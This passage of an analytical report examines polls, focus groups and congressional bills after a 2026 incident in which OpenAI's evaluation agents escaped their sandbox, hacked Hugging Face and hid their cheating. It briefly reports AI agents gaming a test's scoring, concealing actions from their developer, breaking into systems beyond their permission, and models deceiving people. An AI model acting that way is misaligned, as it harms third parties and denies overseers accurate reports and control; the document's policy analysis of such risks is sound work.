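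Removing the executives from the script may have mattered as much as adding the incident. A conservative who distrusts Altman has reason to discount a script that relies on him, and might have responded better to one that left him out. To separate the effects of the two changes, a researcher would need to randomly assign people to four scripts (executives only, incident only, both, and neither). Engagious did not assign people at random, and the script they heard depended on the date of their session.

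The groups were also small, though the memo doesn't give their size. If each round had four groups of ten, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points even in a random sample, and the difference between the rounds would have a margin of about 22. The memo doesn't include scores, so readers can't check whether "sizable" is accurate. It also doesn't name a client. The firm calls its main script "pro-safety" and says the opposing, techno-optimistic script contained a variety of weak arguments, which suggests that the client wanted to know how to win support for regulation. That doesn't make the finding false, since such a client would want to know which messages fail, but a client who favored the opposing side might have paid for a better script.

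Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack before the July groups met, so the July and August rounds compare responses to different scripts, not opinion before and after the incident. METR published its counts of agents and messages six days after the last August group, so the effect probably came from a short account of the incident rather than from those figures.

### Did national opinion move?

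Most focus-group participants first heard about the incident in the sessions, while the general public had to learn of it from the news. The best evidence about public opinion comes from questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after July.

| Question | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 35% in May 2026 | 34% in late July, 36% in August, 39% in September |
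| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters) | About 62% in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters) | 49% in August 2025 | 57% in October 2026 |

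The first row has the most readings. In its July questionnaire, Ipsos (2026) asked, "How would you describe the impact artificial intelligence (AI) is having on society today?" The answers ran from very positive to very negative, with "mix of positive and negative" in the middle. More than half of respondents chose the middle answer in both May and July. In its September report, Reuters described everyone who was neither positive nor negative as unsure or not answering. If Ipsos kept the same answers, that description wrongly presents people with mixed opinions as having no opinion.

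Reuters called September's 39% the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was the same size, the standard formula for simple random samples gives the 3-point rise between them a 95% interval from about −1 to +7 points, so opinion may have soured quite a lot or not at all.

Ipsos reports a design effect of 1.06 for its July poll, which means that weighting increases the variance by 6% and widens the margin of error by about 3%.

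Comparing polls over a longer period gives firmer evidence of a rise. The share rose by 5 points between the poll of 24 to 26 July, which had 1,248 respondents, and September, with an interval of about 1 to 9 points. Measured against the average of July and May, when Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,271 people, the rise was 4.5 points, with an interval of about 1 to 8. Opinion probably did change, but these intervals slightly overstate the rise because September was singled out for having the highest share. Even if opinion had stayed constant, the highest of six polls this size would typically be nearly 2 points above the true figure.

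The July poll began eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The negative share was 34%, one point lower than in May, so the disclosure had no visible effect in its first ten days. If the incident did raise the September figure, it did so after the August investigations or through how other people interpreted it.

Quinnipiac's polls are evidence against a large rise in public concern about AI after the incident. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters call little changed from March. If the September sample was about as big as March's 1,397 people, the confidence interval for the change is about −6 to +2 points before weighting. The 11-point jump that Bloomberg Government reported in March came months before the agents' attack.

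On the question about humankind's future, which is the closest to the subject of the incident, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports roughly the same share of voters in August 2025 and October 2026. This doesn't rule out a rise after July 2026, because the share could have fallen before then. Opposition to AI choosing military targets rose by 8 points over the same period. The Hugging Face incident had nothing to do with weapons, and a more obvious explanation is that the United States had been fighting Iran since early 2026.

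These results don't contradict the focus groups. The effect of an event on national opinion is roughly

national change = share of people who learn of it × average change among them

If 30% of Americans heard about the incident and it made 10% of those people newly negative about AI, the national share with a negative view would rise by 3 points. Polls of 1,300 people would usually miss that change, even though the effect on those who heard would be strong. A pollster would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Reuters/Ipsos interviewed enough people in October (4,506 adults), but Reuters' report on that poll gives no new figure for AI's impact on society.

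### Annual comparisons and late publication

Other pollsters found bigger increases over longer periods. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who say AI will do more to hurt than help society rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, while the share who say it will do more to help fell from 22% to 14%. The shift is real, but two polls a year apart can't show when it happened.

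Other surveys suggest that most of the rise in negative views of AI came before July. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey, conducted from 4 to 11 May, said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year before. By March, Quinnipiac had already recorded most of a year's decline in opinion of AI. Both pollsters found changes similar in size to AP-NORC's 8-point rise before the incident happened, which makes it harder to attribute that rise to the incident.

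Publication dates add to the confusion because two surveys released after the incident collected their data before it, so neither result can be a response to it. Pew released its 2026 figures on 16 September, during heavy news coverage of the incident and its aftermath, but interviewed people in the last week of June. It found 52% more concerned than excited about AI, the same as in August 2023. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, gives the interview dates for this and four other surveys. The Chapman University survey of American fears, published in October, ranked AI harming the political process third, behind corrupt officials and another world war. The researchers collected the data in the spring, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*.

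The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has a better baseline than most pollsters because it asked the same core questions twice, in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July. The second survey ended three days after the first disclosure. In the first survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years and 17% expected a positive one, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). In addition, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A third survey with the same questions would be one of the cleaner ways to measure how opinion changed in the autumn.

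### The same fear in different words

Many of the polls after July asked directly about catastrophic risk, but with wording no pollster had used before the incident. Their results differ greatly.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% of likely voters |
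| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% of adults |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% of registered voters |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | The growth of AI carries a high risk of human extinction | 33% of adults |

The questions explain far more of the difference between these results than the dates do, so the lower figures after the incident don't show that concern collapsed. The June statement combined two claims, so someone who thought the risk was modest but wanted Congress to act had to accept or reject both. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think has a 1% chance of happening. Roser interprets the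 73% as the share of people who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair if the risk can be tiny, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. In ABC's poll, only a third called the risk high.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), published just before the incident, provides a baseline. It reports that, of 1,007 likely voters interviewed on 10 and 11 June, 86% favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 71% favoured mandatory safety tests before release. The institute recruited respondents through opt-in online panels, which anyone can join. Roser excludes such polls from his comparison because they can be badly wrong. In his example, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.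 Careless or dishonest answers distort results most for rare opinions, so they are unlikely to have created the 86% majority, though they may have shifted it by a few points.

Support for rules was already so high in June that the incident could hardly raise it. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important that the country establish guardrails. These figures are similar to June's, but the questions were different, so we can't tell from them whether support changed. They are consistent with the finding from July's focus groups that people wanted the policies before they had heard of any incident.

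Polls on the pace of AI show similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public wants to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reported a survey in which 64% called AI's development "too fast". None of these polls has a comparable figure from before July. In June, two-thirds of the AI Policy Institute's respondents had preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on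 more powerful systems, so the preference for restraint over prohibition predates the incident.

Two of the new questions are closer to what happened at Hugging Face. In the October poll described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. This was the most common fear in the poll, ahead of lost jobs at 65% and far ahead of extinction. The incident is an obvious reason for this concern, but AI hacking had been in the news since April, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Without a figure from June, nobody can tell how much of the concern predates the incident.

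Answers to the other question suggest that the incident didn't change which threat people fear more. Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous agents doing it. The Hugging Face attack was a clear case of the second. Perhaps more people would have chosen human misuse before July. Most respondents may also not have known about the attack, or may have known and sensibly judged that criminals with AI are the bigger danger for now.

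### What else happened in those weeks

If opinion did sour between July and late September, several events other than the incident could have caused it. In early September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, saying that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and other industry leaders endorsed his call. Reuters/Ipsos began its September interviews about five days later.

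These warnings are all speculative, but they were surprising coming from the people who gave them. A researcher who leaves a well-paid job sacrifices income, and a company that asks its own industry to slow down seems to speak against its interest. By the reasoning that applies to newspaper endorsements, both should persuade listeners more than the warnings of 2023 did, when an executive could sign a one-sentence statement and carry on as before. A cynic might still say that a leading company gains from slowing down its rivals.

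The warnings also seem to have reached more people than the incident did. The Straits Times reported that 69% of respondents in the September poll said they had been keeping up with AI companies' calls for a slowdown. In August, most focus group participants had not heard of Hugging Face. The comparison is uneven because the poll used a national sample, while the focus groups included only a few dozen people and took place a month earlier. Poll respondents also tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. But if the true figures were even roughly like these, the warnings were more likely than the incident to move a national poll.

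A before-and-after poll also can't separate the effect of the incident from that of the calls for restraint. The incident may have helped prompt those calls, or at least made editors more willing to put them on the front page, in which case it was indirectly responsible for some of their effect. Someone who read about the resignation in September may have learned about the July attack from the same article. The Reuters report on the poll mentions both within a few paragraphs.

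Jobs are an older and steadier source of worry. In June, before the incident, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reported that 53% had that fear, with little difference by age, sex or education. In October, 84% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was a threat to American workers, a larger share than said so of foreign competition, large corporations or illegal immigration. This belief is reason enough to say that AI harms society, even for someone who has never heard of the Hugging Face incident.

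Data centres also gave many people a local grievance. They are noisy and use a lot of electricity, and companies were building them quickly in 2026. In February and March, 49% of Annenberg's respondents opposed new ones in their area. In May, 55% of Ipsos' respondents opposed one within ten miles of home, while 41% opposed new data centres in the country at all. By October, about two-thirds of respondents in ABC's poll opposed them nationally. Different answer options may account for much of the gap between the two national figures, because 39% chose "neither support nor oppose" in May and ABC's report doesn't mention a middle group of that size.

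A survey experiment would distinguish between these explanations better than more polls would. One group could read a short, accurate account of the incident and another a neutral text. A third could read about the resignation, to compare the effect of an incident with that of a warning. A fourth could read METR's conclusions on motive, to see whether people respond differently when they know that the agents were apparently targeting a test's scoring system. The results would show how the information affects people who receive it, but researchers would still need ordinary polls to learn how many people do.

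### Parties and priorities

In June, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should act on it. The parties were further apart in ABC's October poll, in which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. By then President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", which could have made his supporters less worried.

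It is too early to conclude that the incident became a partisan issue. The parties can't differ much on a statement that nearly everyone agrees with, and a harder question like ABC's can reveal an existing gap. Pew's interviews in June had already found Democrats somewhat more concerned than Republicans, by 56% to 49%. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, and a third of Republicans thought Trump's administration hadn't taken the risks seriously enough.

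In Ipsos polls, 54% of respondents in May and 52% in late July said they didn't know which party would handle AI better. Corruption had the next highest share of undecided respondents in the July poll, at 29%. A party could still become the most trusted on AI, whether by promising rules or by opposing them.

It is harder to tell whether the incident made AI a higher priority. Ipsos does not list AI as an option when it asks about the most important problem facing the country. People who wanted to name it would have had to choose "other", which 8% did in May and 9% in July, or another option such as jobs. The question would therefore probably have missed a rise in how important people considered AI. In June, 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this prediction about politics in general is weak evidence of how AI would affect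 their own votes.

### Outside the United States

There is little evidence from other countries. In New Zealand, Ipsos (2026) found that 40% of respondents were excited about AI, down from 44% in 2025, and that 58% expected it to make the job market worse within three to five years. Ipsos conducted the interviews before the incident, so the figures show only that excitement was also falling outside the United States. No before-and-after comparison from another country seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. One would be valuable from a country with less coverage of the September resignation and fewer disputes over data centres, because there would be fewer other explanations for any change in opinion.

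### What the exit polls can show

The midterm elections on 3 November offered a chance to learn whether any of this affected votes, but the exit polls combined AI and data centres in a single item. A voter's answer could reflect a higher electricity bill, fear of losing a job, or news of 700 agents attacking a company, and the results don't show which.

Voters who fear AI and voters who want limits on data centres are not all the same people. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, while 56% wanted limits on building data centres. Anywhere from 18% to 56% of voters could hold both views. If the overlap is large, the combined question is a passable measure of unease about AI in general. If it is small, most of the people who care about the combined issue may be thinking of noise and power lines.

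Polling by the AI Policy Institute suggests that some opposition to data centres is about the AI they run. When it offered likely voters a choice between banning data centres locally and allowing them with no rules for AI, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements, protections against extreme risks and worker retraining. Because that alternative also covered jobs and transparency, the result doesn't show how much of the 19-point drop came from fear of catastrophe.

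The exit polls can still show how voters who raised the combined issue divided between the parties, and whether they were more common in places with new data centres. If they were much more common there, local building would be a likelier explanation for their concern than the incident, since news of the incident was available everywhere. The result would still describe only people who voted, and it couldn't show a change in opinion without answers to the same question from an earlier election. The exit polls wouldn't support a newly elected member's claim to a mandate to prevent another such incident, or a colleague's conclusion that voters only care about their electricity bills.

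## Lawmakers after the Hugging Face incident, July to December 2026

House members introduced two major AI safety bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. More bills followed, along with a Senate hearing, several letters and a new caucus. None of the federal bills appears to have become law by early December, when an Associated Press report published by WPXI found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

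Many backers of these efforts cited the incident, but a lawmaker can cite an event that didn't change their mind. The table shows what existed before the incident became public and the reason each measure's backers gave for it.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What existed before | Reason its backers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | A finished draft; both sponsors had other AI bills | The incident, and the June order against Anthropic |
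| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | A discussion draft from 4 June | Mostly general risk; one of six sponsors cited the incident |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced 9 September | No known draft | The incident |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune talks | Reported 10 September | An earlier bill | A researcher's resignation from Anthropic |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reported 1 October | No known draft | Hacking by AI agents |
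| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Launched 19 November | One co-chair had sponsored two AI safety bills | The incident, and similar ones at Anthropic |

### A bill drafted before the news

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

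The sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) introduced it a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but they had already written it, so the incident can't have given them the idea. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted text carries a time stamp of 13 July, three days before the disclosure, though the article's headline wrongly puts the bill's introduction before the breach.

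Both sponsors had worked on AI legislation before. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, was working on a comprehensive AI bill in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). In April 2026 he and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a package of AI measures that grew out of a task force they had led. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had his own bill on reporting AI incidents, which the House received on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

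The incident gave Lieu and Moran a vivid example and a reason to act quickly. On 6 August, after Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents, Lieu said that the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, he repeated the call for a kill switch. Kingdon describes advocates who do this, attaching a ready solution to one problem after another. The practice is legitimate, because new evidence can support a view that advocates already held, and other members may find it persuasive.

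Lieu also described the incident more carefully than many people did, writing in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that the model "was not being malicious" and "was just trying to finish its homework". He concluded that advanced models will stop at nothing to complete a task, that a sandbox (a sealed test environment) can fail to contain them, and that a model that does this much damage without malice could do more if someone with bad intentions used it.

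### Would the Kill Switch Act cover the incident?

The day they introduced the bill, its sponsors said it "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), meaning the Hugging Face attack and the jailbreak that led to the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text makes it doubtful that it addresses the problems caused by either incident.

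The bill covers four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

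All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.

The agents' behaviour fits the third description well, because they spent days trying to hide their cheating from OpenAI. But OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. The sponsors could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment" and the open internet isn't one. That reply works for red-teaming but not for "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still running and the agents were still trying to do well in it.

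A court might accept either reading. The company would choose between them first, because DHS would not know about an incident inside a test unless somebody reported it.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because without it a company might have to report every successful demonstration, including staged blackmail, and might run fewer tests to avoid reporting them. A narrower exclusion could protect those tests just as well, for example one that applied only while a model's actions stayed inside the test environment.

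It is also unclear which models the bill covers. The bill applies to companies that make a powerful system available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Roll Call reported that the attack involved a released GPT model and another that OpenAI had not yet released. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the unreleased model falls outside the bill because it has earned nothing. If all of OpenAI's models count together, the company qualifies through its older products, and the unreleased model is covered if it cost more than $100 million in computing to develop.

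DHS could settle this second question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and every year after that. Roll Call reported that the agency would also determine which incidents count. But the clause on updating definitions doesn't mention incidents, so Congress would probably have to fix the testing exclusion itself.

Even if the bill had applied, a kill switch would have been little use in July. OpenAI didn't identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended, so nobody would have known which system to shut down. The bill would have required a report within 15 days, but OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role within about a day of finding out. The sandbox failed, as Lieu acknowledges in his second lesson, and the bill sets no standard for containing a test.

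The bill is no easier to apply to the Fable 5 case, because DHS could order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", and a jailbreak isn't clearly any of the four kinds of covered incident. The bill is better suited to a model already on sale that conceals its actions or resists being shut down.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) listed as an open question whether the bill would cover an incident that began in internal testing.

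### The FRONTIER Act fits the incident better

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) the same day. The bill requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. The very largest must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess their precautions continuously.

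This bill also followed an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) gives its length as 269 pages. The draft already defined critical safety incidents and independent verification organisations. The press release for the July bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026) quotes all six sponsors. Only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned the incident, saying it was the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

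The text did change between June and July, but people attributed the changes to arguments and expert advice. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the six, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, praised the narrower limits on state law and the strong audit provisions, and credited "substantial engagement and feedback".

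The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the June draft set its thresholds by revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without having any duties under the bill. The July version applies its basic duties to anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold. The writer had complained about the revenue loophole in an earlier post, though that doesn't show the sponsors had read it.

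The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model, and that clause has no exception for testing. The bill also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. As in California's SB 53, deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking rather than deception, so that exception may not have applied.

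According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to justify its order if the developer asked for a hearing. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face lost control of some internal datasets and credentials, which alone falls far short of that threshold.

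Trahan's office dated this summary 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, and it already lists loss of control. Her staff could hardly have designed the definition around the incident that quickly. The sponsors seem to have written a rule that fits the incident by thinking about risks in general, which supports the view that lawmakers can write useful rules before the evidence arrives, although the Kill Switch Act shows that such rules can also fail to fit events.

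### A resignation and the Senate's leaders

In the second week of September, a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, seems to have moved some of the most powerful senators. Coxon resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". He warned that the race between laboratories to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Like the open letters of 2023, his warning was speculative.

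LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report from 10 September that Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Republican Ted Cruz of Texas and Republican majority leader John Thune were discussing a bipartisan AI safety bill. People who knew about the talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive, and they thought the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterms.

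This is the strongest counter-example to the idea that lawmakers need evidence before they act. The Hugging Face attack had been public for almost two months by then, and METR had published its findings two weeks earlier. If the report is right, Coxon's resignation did more than either to bring the man who controlled the Senate's schedule into negotiations. Unlike a technical report, Coxon's warning was easy for anyone to understand.

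This account calls for caution, partly because the sources were anonymous and had an interest in making the talks sound urgent. The summer's incidents may also have made Coxon's warning more believable to the senators. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) calls the proposal a "revived" bill, so the resignation may have changed the bill's timing more than anyone's beliefs.

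Industry pressure is another possible cause. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass basic AI safety legislation. This gave any senator who had held back for fear of hurting American companies less reason to do so. OpenAI's position was only partly against its own interest, because a national law might also spare it from complying with different rules in every state.

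The talks did not produce a law before the election. The House had one week of business left before its break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack in a letter that called the company's conduct "reckless". The press reported the letter on 10 September. On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said Altman had declined to appear.

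Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Roughly 12% of them joined the shared message board, and about 7% took part in the attack. Most of the agents therefore did not join in, but these percentages aren't the odds that any one agent will go wrong, because the agents influenced each other through the board.

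Painter also said that breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort by the agents to cheat and hide it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told senators that researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people, and called the recent incidents "warning shots". Asked how far off AI systems were from reasoning in a way humans can't clearly interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months." He was referring to an OpenAI model that researchers had studied the year before, whose reasoning was not entirely in English.

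Three of the five witnesses Liu quotes came from organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour or forecast AI's development. Altman was absent, so the committee did not hear from the company that ran the test. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos made the more modest claim that AI was making familiar attacks faster and easier. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

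The argument at the hearing was mostly about what to do, as it had been in the state legislatures before 2023. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents operate freely.

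Ernst and Gallego could both be right, because China could restrict agents at home and still compete to build more capable models. Competition with China is a much stronger objection to a pause than to most of the bills before Congress. A duty to report incidents, for instance, would hardly slow an American company.

### Who pays when an agent breaks in

At the hearing, Hawley asked why the ordinary legal principle of "if you break it, you pay for it" shouldn't apply. By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

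The AI Agent Accountability Act is among the bills most likely to have resulted from the incident, because it addresses what happened and no earlier draft is known. The hearing probably had little influence on the text, which was ready within a day. Hawley had already been proposing AI rules with Democrats since 2023, but the incident may have changed which rule he thought most urgent.

The bill also addresses a legal problem. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal statutes usually require proof of what a person intended, which is difficult when an agent acts by itself. He recommended strict liability, under which a company is responsible whether or not it was careless, but only for cases of injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack involved none of these, so a law on Ohm's model might not have covered it. Existing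 law may already cover the attack. The day before the hearing, a legal group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and OpenAI called the suit meritless.

Two other September bills contain provisions that lawmakers could have drawn from the incident. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the attack when they announced one of them, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents, so these guidelines address what went wrong more closely than a kill switch does.

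Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that their definition includes the ability to break into secured systems without authorisation. The bill lists other criteria, such as speeding up AI research and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would already count as superintelligent if the ability to break into secured systems were enough by itself.

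### Letters and a caucus

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote twice to Jay Clayton, who led the White House's task force on superintelligence. In October they asked for a national strategy on AI safety and cyberdefence. On 18 November they asked for AI tools to defend computer systems and for strong security standards for AI agents.

In their November letter, the senators cited flaws that AI had found in the programming language PHP, rogue AI that had disrupted banking services, and data breaches at Japanese companies. They also cited a test in which a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without permission. The senators were therefore following the technical news closely, and their second request was more specific than their first. But the letter committed them to very little and left the decision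 to the White House.

A day later, 26 House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus said in its press release that the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's similar incidents had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks". Seven of the founders were Republicans, even though the White House opposed regulating AI. Their membership is a somewhat better sign of conviction than a Democrat's, because they joined against the wishes of a president from their own party.

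Joining the caucus takes little commitment, though, and the number of founding members doesn't show how many were new to the subject. Moran, one of the three co-chairs, plainly was not. The caucus may do more to change minds in future. It plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members, and to assess AI incidents quickly.

### Trump's objection and the voluntary accord

President Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

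Trump's question was a good one, but the answer doesn't necessarily support his suspicion. If executives ask for rules that could ruin them, the obvious explanation is that they believe the danger is real. His suspicion is reasonable only if they have a hidden motive, such as burdening smaller rivals. Rules that bankrupted the leading companies would be a poor way to do that, so he would also have to think the executives expected much weaker rules than the ones he described.

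On 29 September, the day before the Senate hearing, Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump encouraged the industry's "self-policing", although the accord allows for later regulation.

The accord and the FRONTIER Act both involve outside auditors, so the White House and the bill's sponsors disagreed more about whether to require audits than about whether audits were useful. A company that refused an audit could have to pay up to $1 million a day for each violation under the Act, but it could simply stop taking part in a voluntary accord. The accord could also weaken the case for a law, because lawmakers who doubted the need for one could point out that the companies had already agreed to audits.

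### California brings back outside assessment

In September California enacted two laws on AI assessment and auditing. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits the law covers.

Scott Wiener had given up outside audits, among other provisions, to get SB 53 passed a year earlier. Their partial return suggests that opinion in Sacramento had moved towards stronger oversight, but legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, before the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them in the same week that Coxon resigned and OpenAI began lobbying Congress, so the timing doesn't identify a cause. He could also sign them without contradicting his veto of SB 1047, because neither law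 contains that bill's shutdown requirement.

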